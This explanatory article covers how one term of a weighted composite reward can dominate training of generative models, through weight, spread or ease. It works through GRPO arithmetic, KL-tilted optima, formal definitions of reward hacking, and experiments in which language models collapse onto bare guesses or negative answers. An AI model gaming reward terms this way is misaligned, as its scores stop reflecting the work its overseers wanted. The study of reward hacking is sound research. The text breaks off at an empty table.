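# Over-weighting one term of a composite reward in generative models

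## What is a composite reward, and what does it mean for one term to dominate?

A composite reward is a single score that combines several separately measured terms, usually as a weighted sum. Developers use such scores to tune generative models, which produce text, images or molecular structures, when no single measurement covers everything they want. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, one point for solving a maths problem correctly and one point for answering in fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a version trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The version trained on the sum of the two points gave only a wrong guess, 1, in eight tokens.

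A long correct answer and a short wrong one each earned exactly one point, so the total reward did not favour solving the problem, and the point for brevity was much easier to earn.

### How a generator learns from a score

Developers usually optimise a generator against a score by sampling several outputs, scoring each one, and adjusting the model's parameters to make high scorers likelier and low scorers less likely. They then sample from the changed model and repeat the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the last step of training chat models on human preferences this way. The scores in that case come from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's preferences. This loop only requires the score to be a number. If the score is a differentiable function of the output, as it is when a neural network rates pictures, developers can instead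 pass its gradient directly back into the generator. Another alternative, common in molecule design, is search, in which developers produce many candidates, keep the best scorers, vary them and repeat. All these methods favour whatever raises the score, so each goes wrong when the score is badly balanced.

Developers combine terms because every single measurement leaves something out. A check of the final answer takes no account of length or layout, and unit tests certify that a program works without regard to its speed. The standard remedy is to measure the missing quality too and add it in:

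R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_K·r_K

Each r is a term, and each w is its weight, the number developers multiply the term by before adding. The primary term measures success at the task, such as correctness, and auxiliary terms shape how the model does the task. Developers usually add the terms, but they can combine them in other ways. A gate, for example, counts one term only when the output has satisfied another.

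*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a composite reward that worked roughly as intended. The reward for a preliminary version was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy term and a format term, which rewarded placing the reasoning between designated tags. That version sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, so for the final model the developers added a term for the proportion of words in the target language. Their tests showed that this slightly reduced performance, which they accepted for readability. A small, known loss on the primary term in exchange for something people want is not a failure of the method, and should not by itself count as over-weighting.

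DeepSeek trained this model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, requires a second network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network. Developers sample a group of G outputs for the same prompt and use the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of output i, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

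A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores in the group scatter. The group had 64 outputs in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*; four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model gives one long right answer, two short wrong guesses and one long wrong answer, and that developers score them for correctness and brevity.

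| Output | Correctness | Brevity | R, weights 1 and 1 | Advantage | R, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.72 |
| Short guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −0.48 |
| Short guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −0.48 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.76 |

With equal weights, the group's mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Training reinforces each guess as strongly as the worked solution, and since there are two guesses, it reinforces guessing twice as much in total. The next group will probably contain more guesses. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guesses score below the group's average, so training discourages them, at least in this group.

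The formula subtracts the group's mean reward, so a term on which all outputs in the group score the same has no influence on which of them training favours, however large its weight. It also divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole reward by ten has no effect. The effect of a weight therefore depends on its size relative to the other weights and on how much each term varies.

Developers also want to keep the model from drifting into strange territory in pursuit of reward. They compare it with a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reward optimisation, and charge for the statistical distance between the two. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for training on human feedback. In the present notation it is:

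maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an output, E an average over prompts and outputs, π the tuned model (called the "policy" in this literature) and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an output and the reference model's, averaged over the tuned model's outputs. The second part of the objective is the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient β.

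The original form of GRPO estimates the penalty for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the tuned one. The penalty is zero for a token equally likely under both models. For a token that training has made ten times likelier, it is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, which is then multiplied by a coefficient β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, giving a penalty of 0.056, and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, giving 0.0014. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the tuned model every 400 training steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in the run that produced the bare guess.

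### Three routes to dominance

The dominant term in a composite reward is the one that in practice determines which outputs training reinforces, whatever its stated weight. A term can dominate because its weight is large, because its scores vary widely between outputs, or because the model can easily raise it.

The most obvious way for a term to dominate is to have a large stated weight. Reversing the last pair of weights in the table, to 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for brevity, gives the only right answer in the group an advantage of −0.88 and each wrong guess +1.00. Training then discourages the correct solution. Anyone who reads the reward formula can at least suspect the problem.

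The spread of each term's scores also affects its influence, but is harder to see because it does not appear in the formula. Suppose that four pictures made from one prompt score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 for fidelity to the prompt, and 6.5, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.0 for visual appeal on a ten-point scale. With equal weights, their totals are 7.20, 6.22, 5.74 and 4.76. Despite the equal weights, the reward in effect has only one term, because it ranks the pictures just as visual appeal alone would, with the most faithful picture last.

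Even when weights and scales match, one term can still dominate because it is easier to satisfy. In the opening example, correctness and brevity both take the values 0 and 1 and count equally in the sum. But a model can earn the brevity point by writing anything short, whereas it has to solve the problem to earn the correctness point. Short outputs therefore turn up more often, so training reinforces them more often, and they displace other outputs. Wang and colleagues describe a similar tendency in learned rewards, where optimisation shifts probability towards surface features such as length or deferential phrasing because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

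### Over-weighted terms and flawed terms

A dominant term may measure something desirable or something nobody wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for cases where the reward in use and the intended reward contain the same desiderata but assign them different relative importance. In its traffic control example, the intended reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions. The paper distinguishes misweighting from measuring a concept by the wrong quantities and from measuring the right quantity over too narrow a domain, such as vehicle speed only near the point where lanes merge. Misspecification is evidently not always harmful, since performance on the intended reward fell for five of the nine deliberately misspecified rewards of these kinds.

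Over-weighting a sound term puts the model at the wrong point on the trade-off curve (also called the Pareto front), the set of outcomes where raising one term means lowering another. Brevity is a sound term, since short correct solutions exist and people like them. Li and colleagues also trained models with a flawed term, which gave a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. Reducing the weight is a reasonable repair for brevity, but the negative-answer term should be removed because no weight above zero makes sense for it.

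In practice the two faults often arrive together. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is real acceptability, s is some feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches its purpose. Put such a term into a composite reward with weight w, and the spurious feature earns w·(1 − α) per unit. Doubling the weight doubles the payment for the flaw. At a low weight the other terms may hold the flaw in check. At a high one the optimiser searches out exactly those outputs on which s is large, and these need not be the outputs on which q is large. The paper includes a small worked case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive beforehand.

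A flaw in a reward term can also make that term more likely to dominate, because a spurious feature is often easier for the model to produce than the quality it accompanied in the data. When a model produces flattery or oversaturated pictures, it is therefore hard to tell whether the term's weight was too high or its measurement too crude, and quite possibly both were.

### Reward hacking and its formal definition

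The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward is the goal that score stands for. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In over-optimisation, both rewards tend to rise early in training, but from some point on the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The proxy does not show when this decline begins, so finding that point requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of quality that is not part of the reward, such as fresh human ratings.

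If the process goes far enough, the model produces degenerate outputs, which score well on the composite reward but are useless or absurd to the people who set it. Wang and colleagues argue that when large models fail, they seldom collapse completely and more often give answers that only look good to the evaluator. The bare guess is a counterexample, though Li and colleagues produced it by adding a synthetic brevity term for their experiment.

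Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) what it earns under another. The two functions form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Some change of behaviour, from policy π to π′, improves the score under one reward, J₁, and worsens it under the other, J₂. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, this change is reward hacking.

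Their example of a cleaning robot is a composite reward with the wrong weights. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot's reward counts each room as 1. This error is harmless because a set of rooms that scores higher under the equal weights is never worth less than one that scores lower. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the robot's reward still ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), although their true values are 2.5 and 3. A moderate change in what people value has made the same weights hackable.

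The robot can only clean or leave each room, which gives eight policies. Generative models choose at random among outputs, with adjustable probabilities, which makes unhackability much harder to achieve. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all such randomised policies only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every composite reward is hackable by this standard. The definition therefore establishes that hacking is possible, but doesn't predict that it will happen in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they call their definitions conservative.

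*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hackability relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a tuned model, applying it in practice means checking whether optimisation left people worse off than the untuned model would have.

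Li and colleagues extend the original definition to composite rewards. They say multi-reward hacking occurs when every policy that maximises the combined score has some alternative that scores lower on it but higher on the true reward. They treat this as a property of the combination rather than of any single term, so a sound measure of correctness and a sound measure of brevity can together reward guessing. Whether hacking has occurred also depends on what the developers wanted. If they valued a short reply as highly as a correct one, the eight-token guess was worth as much to them as the 205-token solution, and preferring it would not count as hacking.

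## Why does maximising a weighted sum sacrifice the other terms, and when does it not?

Even a perfect optimiser, one that always found the output with the highest composite reward, would sacrifice some terms to others. How much it sacrifices depends on the weights and on which combinations of scores the model can produce. Take an image generator whose reward has a term for style, with weight w, and a term for quality, with weight 1 − w. Suppose that each gain in style costs an equal amount of quality, so that a picture with style x has quality 1 − x. The composite reward is then

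R = w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·x

Suppose a picture with style x has quality 1 − x, where x runs from 0 to 1, and its reward is wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). For a fixed weight w, the reward is a straight line in x. If w is below 0.5, the line slopes down and the best picture has quality 1 and no style. If w is above 0.5, the line slopes up and the best picture has style 1 and no quality. At exactly 0.5, all pictures have the same reward. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore switches the best picture from one extreme to the other, and no weight makes a picture with some of each the single best.

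Now suppose the first gains in style reduce quality only slightly and later ones reduce it more, so that a picture with style x has quality √(1 − x²). The trade-off curve is a quarter circle. The style score that maximises the weighted sum is w/√(w² + (1 − w)²), which changes smoothly with the weight.

| Style weight | Style at the optimum | Quality at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
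| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a weight of 0.8, style counts four times as much as quality, so the optimum is where a further small gain in style would lower quality by four times as much. At 0.9, it is where the loss would be nine times the gain. By then there is little style left to gain, so raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.02 to style and lowers quality by 0.13.

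Maximising a weighted sum sacrifices other terms because a gain on one term can offset any loss on another at a fixed rate. People seldom judge outputs this way. A picture that shows nothing they asked for is useless to them however attractive it is, but its style score still counts in full toward the sum.

### Which points on the curve a weighted sum can reach

*ParetoChat* (2026) credits the weighted-sum method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces knowledge of its main weakness to work by Koski in 1985 and by Das and Dennis in 1997. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates two relevant theorems. If every weight is positive, the output that maximises the sum lies on the trade-off curve. The converse, that some choice of weights leads to each point on the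 curve, requires the set of achievable scores, together with all worse scores, to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the set is not convex, there may be good compromises that no choice of weights leads to.

On a plot of quality against style, all score pairs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Raising the total moves the line outward, and the optimum is the last achievable point it touches. If the trade-off curve bulges outward, changing the weights moves this point gradually along the curve. If the curve bends inward, the line last touches it at one of its ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) concludes that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions, which makes them risky when nobody knows the curve's shape beforehand.

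Three outputs show both cases. One scores 1 for style and 0 for quality, another scores 0 for style and 1 for quality, and a compromise scores m on both. The weights add up to 1, so the compromise's weighted sum is always m, while the better extreme's is the larger of the two weights. If m is 0.9, the compromise has the highest sum for every style weight between 0.1 and 0.9, so even a badly wrong weight in that range does no harm. If m is 0.4, no weighting selects the compromise, because the larger weight is always at least 0.5. The compromise is still on the trade-off curve, since neither extreme beats it on both terms. *ParetoChat* calls such a point "unsupported".

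The straight trade-off lies on the border between these cases. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves for a test problem of this kind that trying infinitely many weights and keeping one solution for each finds at most three points on the curve: the two ends and whichever point the search happens to reach when the weights are equal. Developers who try many weights in the hope of finding a balanced model can therefore find only extremes, and trying more weights will not help.

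A generator chooses at random among outputs, so it can mix the two extremes. If it produces each one half the time, it averages 0.5 on both terms, which beats a model that always produces the compromise with m = 0.4. Mixing outputs fills in every inward bend in the trade-off curve, but only for average scores. Each user sees single outputs, and half of those are stylish pictures with no subject. The average reward is the same for this model as for one that always scores 0.5 on both terms.

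Experiments rarely trace a whole trade-off curve for a generative model, but Li and colleagues report three results that let us estimate its shape. Trained on correctness alone, the larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 63.4% of held-out problems within four attempts, with answers averaging 310 tokens. With a gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct, it solved 58.1% in 175 tokens. With a plain sum of correctness and brevity, it solved 22.0% in nine tokens. Cutting the first 135 tokens lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and cutting the next 166 lowered it by another 36.1. Accuracy falls faster as answers get shorter, so the curve bulges outward, and a suitable weighted sum of accuracy and length could in principle select a good compromise. An inward bend therefore does not explain the plain sum's failure here.

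### Terms without an upper limit

Some weighted sums have no optimum at all. The textbook's example is a rectangle that should have a large area and a small perimeter. The best rectangles for this purpose are squares, and a square with side s has area s² and perimeter 4s. With weights of 0.5 on each, the composite reward is

R = 0.5·s² − 2·s

Suppose the reward for a square is 0.5 times its area minus 0.5 times its perimeter. The derivative is zero at a side of 2, which gives the lowest reward, −2. The reward is 0 at a side of 4 and 4,800 at a side of 100, and it keeps rising without limit. This happens for any positive weight on area, because area grows with the square of the side and perimeter only in proportion to it. Reducing the area weight to 0.01 and raising the perimeter weight to 0.99 moves the break-even side from 4 to 396, but the reward still rises without limit beyond that.

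A similar problem arises when one term has an upper limit and another does not. If correctness runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, it can never contribute more than 1 to the total. An unbounded term with a weight of only 0.01 contributes more than that once its score exceeds 100. Lowering the weight further raises the score needed before sacrificing correctness increases the total, but a high enough score will still do so. Penalised logP, a score for molecules that rises as their carbon chains lengthen, is unbounded in this way. In practice, a cap on output size often limits such a term, and the output with the highest composite reward is then likely to be at that cap.

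### How the reference model shifts the optimum

The KL penalty changes the optimum in a way that one can calculate exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. Fix a prompt and treat the probability π(y) of each output y as a number to choose, with the condition that all the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

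R(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the condition. Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt.

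*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits the result to Levine (2018) and proves that the maximum is unique. The formula is older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it as the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, finds it in control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and argues that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

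Consider what the formula implies for over-weighting. Suppose that for some prompt a generator has two possible outputs. The ordinary one has a reference probability of 0.999, a style score of 0.2 and a quality score of 0.9. The degenerate one has a reference probability of 0.001, style 1 and quality 0. Quality has a weight of 1, and β is 0.1. The ratio between the two outputs' probabilities in the tuned model is

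π*(degenerate)/π*(ordinary) = (0.001/0.999)·exp((R_degenerate − R_ordinary)/0.1)

The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of three terms. The degenerate output's higher style score raises it and its lower quality score lowers it, with both differences divided by β. The third term is large and negative because the reference model hardly ever produces the degenerate output.

| Style weight | Gain from style | Loss from quality | Handicap from the reference model | Total | Share of degenerate outputs |
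|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | −9 | −6.9 | −7.9 | 0.04% |
| 2 | +16 | −9 | −6.9 | +0.1 | 52% |
| 3 | +24 | −9 | −6.9 | +8.1 | 99.97% |

With a style weight of 1, tuning makes the degenerate output rarer than it was in the reference model. With a weight of 2, it is as common as the ordinary output, and with a weight of 3, the model produces almost nothing else. Most of this change happens between weights of 1.5 and 2.5, where the degenerate share rises from about 2% to 98%. Developers who test weights of 1 and 1.5 would see almost no degenerate outputs and might assume the next increase is safe too.

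The same calculation gives the penalty for a degenerate output. Moving nearly all the probability to an output with a reference probability of 0.001 incurs a penalty of β·ln(1000), or 0.69 here. With a style weight of 2, the degenerate output's reward is 0.7 higher than the ordinary one's, just enough to offset the penalty. With a weight of 3, it is 1.5 higher. The penalty grows slowly as outputs become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. For an output that the reference model would produce once in a trillion attempts, it is 2.76. A reward term without an upper limit can outweigh any such penalty, so only outputs with a reference probability of exactly zero are ruled out.

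With the penalty, the style weight can reach 1.99 before the degenerate output wins, compared with 1.125 without it. At a weight of 2, doubling β to 0.2 reduces the share of degenerate outputs from 52% to about 3%, and halving it to 0.05 raises the share to 99.9%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that once β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model. It also predicts that if a network cannot represent the ideal tilted distribution exactly, training with a small β will drive it towards a few high-scoring outputs, so that it loses the variety the penalty was meant to preserve.

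In the present notation, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any policy falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. With a style weight of 3, a model that stayed at the reference would have an objective value of 1.50, against 2.31 at the optimum. Training can therefore raise the objective substantially by moving the model all the way to the degenerate output.

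The formula gives the optimal policy for the stated objective, but a particular training method may produce a different one. GRPO, for example, rescales rewards within each group before applying the penalty, so the effective strength of β varies from prompt to prompt. The formula also describes the case where training finds the degenerate output, but a model that produces it once in a thousand attempts may not sample it for some time.

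### Leaving a term out altogether

A weight of zero is the extreme case of under-weighting, and it is common because every quality that developers don't measure has a weight of zero. With a zero weight, the first theorem on weighted sums guarantees only that no other output is better on every term at once. Another output might be better on the omitted term and equally good on all the others, but it would receive the same composite reward.

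Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how bad this can get. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a system optimises a proxy reward that contains only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make the following assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute that it contains.
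- Attributes compete for limited resources. A continuous constraint, which tightens as any attribute rises, limits which combinations are feasible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system continues until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

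This need not be a disaster, as the lowest value of an attribute may be tolerable. Their second theorem states when it is one. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation pushes the person's utility to that level or below if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the permitted kind if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable. The theorem covers all increasing proxies, so adjusting the weights of the included terms cannot help.

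The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The person's utility is the sum of four values, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No value can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four values are 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise to 14.1. Reaching that value takes diversity and well-being to zero, and utility falls to 14.1, below its starting value.

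Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using sensitivity, the utility that a small increase in an attribute adds per unit of resource used. In this example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for the attributes in the proxy and 0.07 for the omitted ones, so moving resources to the proxy attributes raises utility. When every attribute reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources lowers utility. They prove more generally that optimising a proxy containing the most sensitive attributes improves utility for small enough changes, as long as the system does not waste resources. Optimising an incomplete reward can therefore help for a while, and the theorem on unlimited loss applies if nobody stops the optimisation or changes the reward.

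The theorem's assumptions only partly fit generative models. Many terms have a minimum that limits the loss; accuracy, for example, cannot fall below zero. A model also tends to be far from the trade-off curve before tuning, so it can improve on several qualities at once. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, with zero weight on brevity, average answer length fell from 497 tokens to 310, while the share of problems solved within four attempts rose from 7.6% to 63.4%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also gave shorter answers after training. The theorem applies only if cutting an omitted attribute frees resources for the others, and in this case longer answers evidently did not produce more correct ones.

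On a trade-off curve like the one in the recommendation example, moderately wrong weights are a minor problem, but omitting a term is a serious one. Suppose the developers include diversity and well-being but give them half the weight of the other two terms. The utility at the optimum is then 19.0, only 5% below the maximum. It falls to 15.5 with a tenth of the weight and to 14.1 with none. Near the correct weights, small shifts between attributes barely change utility because the attributes are almost equally valuable.

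### Experiments with wrong weights

The first systematic test gave roughly this pattern. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulated tasks, which were traffic control, policy during a COVID epidemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. These agents choose actions and do not generate text or pictures, but their rewards are composite and the experiments varied how capable the agents were. Four of the nine rewards contained the right terms with the wrong weights:

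| Task | What the reward under-weighted | Did the intended reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID policy | Cost to health | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for jerky movement | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm by this measure, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing too narrowly. One of those four left the political cost of restrictions out of the COVID task. The paper classifies this as measuring a concept by the wrong quantities, but omitting a term is also equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Larger models optimising this reward imposed restrictions earlier, before many infections were visible. That kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it incurred a political cost that the reward did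 not include. In the same task, under-weighting the health cost without removing it did no harm.

Three of the four wrong weights appear safe in the table but may not be, because the table records only the effect of model size. In the Atari game, the length of training also mattered. The intended reward was for staying alive as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the reward in use under-weighted smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but further training raised the reward in use and lowered the intended one. A benchmark in the same paper also casts doubt on the traffic results. One of the researchers labelled trained agents as acceptable or problematic by comparing their intended reward with that of other agents, and left out ambiguous cases. Under the misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 agents in one road layout and 9 of 12 in the other were labelled problematic. These labels are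 relative to the other agents, so they don't show that the wrong weights made the agents worse than correct weights would have.

The sudden declines are perhaps the most important finding for anyone who tunes weights by trial and error. In four of the nine cases, the intended reward dropped sharply once models passed a certain size, and the agents' behaviour changed in kind. In the clearest example, a traffic reward used average speed in place of commute time. Small models let a car merge from a slip road, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger models kept the car on the slip road for good, so the highway stayed fast but the car's passengers were stuck. A more capable agent can reach behaviour that a weaker one cannot, and a newly available extreme may earn more reward than any compromise. The jump then resembles the one in the straight trade-off, except that capability changes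 instead of the weight. Checking whether the substitute reward agreed with the intended one would have given little warning, because the two were positively correlated in most cases where hacking occurred.

More recent experiments confirm that wrong weights can be harmless. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained a controller to reduce the heat that a fluid carries by convection. Its objective includes two auxiliary terms for smooth control, and the researchers varied the weight of each from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The measure of heat transfer stayed between 1.851 and 1.914. Changing only the random seed, at the normal weights, gave values from 1.834 to 2.111, so the weights affected heat transfer less than the seed did. Raising one of the weights a hundredfold still reduced the roughness of the control pattern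 from 0.729 to 0.245. According to the paper, many control policies reduce heat transfer about equally well, and the smoothness terms merely select among them, so they can be satisfied without sacrificing the primary term.

Where terms do conflict, the right weight can depend on seemingly unrelated settings. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) used a weighted sum to steer a robot, controlled by a generative model, towards a requested route. A weight of 1 was best at a steering step size of 8, but at a step size of 32 success dropped to 55.6%. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but performed worse at the smallest. With very large weights, success returned to the level of the unsteered model, but a separate measure showed that the robot had stopped following the requested route. The researchers found that their own method, which ranks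 the objectives by priority, was less sensitive to its settings than the fixed weight, but they did not claim that it was significantly more successful on average.

Li and colleagues tested this most directly for language models by training Qwen3-1.7B on correctness plus the flawed term that rewards negative answers, with weights for that term from 0.1 to 0.5. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but in every run the model eventually gave negative answers almost all the time. Qwen3-4B did well with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, solving 61.6% of the problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it reached with correctness alone. When brevity replaced negative answers as the auxiliary term at the same weight, that model collapsed to nine-token answers and solved 21.3%. Whether a weight is safe may therefore depend on both the model and the term.

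Capability also had a different effect here than in the traffic experiments, since the smaller model collapsed onto one term and the larger one did not. A plausible reason is that a model of any size can easily put a minus sign before an answer, whereas solving the problem becomes easier as models improve. In the traffic task, exploiting the reward was itself the difficult part. Size alone does not prevent collapse, however, because Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model, also collapsed when correctness and negative answers were weighted equally.

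Where *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* finds that tuning on feedback improves welfare, it assumes a stable objective that matches what people want. If people's priorities differ or change, concentrating the model on one fixed set of weights makes it less useful to people with other priorities. A weight that is harmless for the developers who chose it can therefore be wrong for later users.

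The collapse of Qwen3-1.7B cannot be explained by the optimum of the weighted sum, because the model ended with less than half the composite reward that the same network could have earned by solving the problems. Trained on correctness alone, it answered about 31% of held-out problems correctly and gave negative answers about 4% of the time. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, that behaviour would earn an average reward of about 0.28. The model trained on those weights answered only 2–3% correctly and almost always gave a negative answer, which earns about 0.12. Training had increased the share of outputs that earned the easier reward for negative answers.

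## How can a term dominate through its spread rather than its weight?

GRPO learns only from differences between outputs for the same prompt, so a term with widely scattered scores can determine what training reinforces even when the weights are equal. In the earlier example of four pictures, the standard deviation was 0.022 for prompt fidelity scores and 0.90 for visual appeal scores. Adding the two scores with equal weights has the same effect as putting them on a common scale and weighting visual appeal about 40 times as heavily.

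Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each term steers GRPO. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of term k across the outputs for one prompt, σ the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_k the sum of the term's covariances with all the other terms. In a very large group, the correlation between the term and the advantage is

Corr(r_k, A) = (σ_k² + X_k) / (σ·σ_k)

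The proof starts from the advantage, which is the total reward minus its mean, divided by σ. Its covariance with term k is therefore the term's covariance with the total, divided by σ. Term k itself contributes σ_k² to the covariance with the total, and the other terms contribute X_k. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing its covariance with term k by σ_k gives their correlation.

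For uncorrelated terms, X_k is zero and the correlation is σ_k/σ. Two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. The narrow term then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage, and the wide term has a correlation of 0.98. Squaring 0.98 gives the wide term's share of the variance in the advantage, which is 96%. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so the narrow term would need five times the wide term's weight to have equal influence.

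Conflict between the terms makes this worse. If the same two terms correlate at −0.5, the narrow one correlates at −0.33 with the advantage, so training pushes that term down even though its weight is positive.

MO-GRPO, the remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each term separately before adding:

A_i = Σ_k (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

Here r_k,i is the score of output i on term k, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Every normalised term has a standard deviation of 1, so each of K uncorrelated terms has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For two terms, the correlation is 0.71, whatever their original spreads. In the conflicting example, both correlations become 0.5.

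### Readable Japanese that is not Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a system repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average rewards. Each of the 50 options returned three reward terms, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first term was subtracted from the second. Over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, GRPO learned the two narrower terms slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO found a better policy faster. The goals did not conflict, since the same option is best on average for all three terms. The widest term was also the noisiest, with noise of 10 against a difference of about 1 between the options' true averages, which shows that a wide spread can give the most influence to the least informative term.

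In their translation experiments, they used rewards that developers might plausibly choose to train three language models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward combined BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, with jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. As a held-out measure, they had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

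| Model | Accuracy before / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Readability before / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Win rate GRPO / MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
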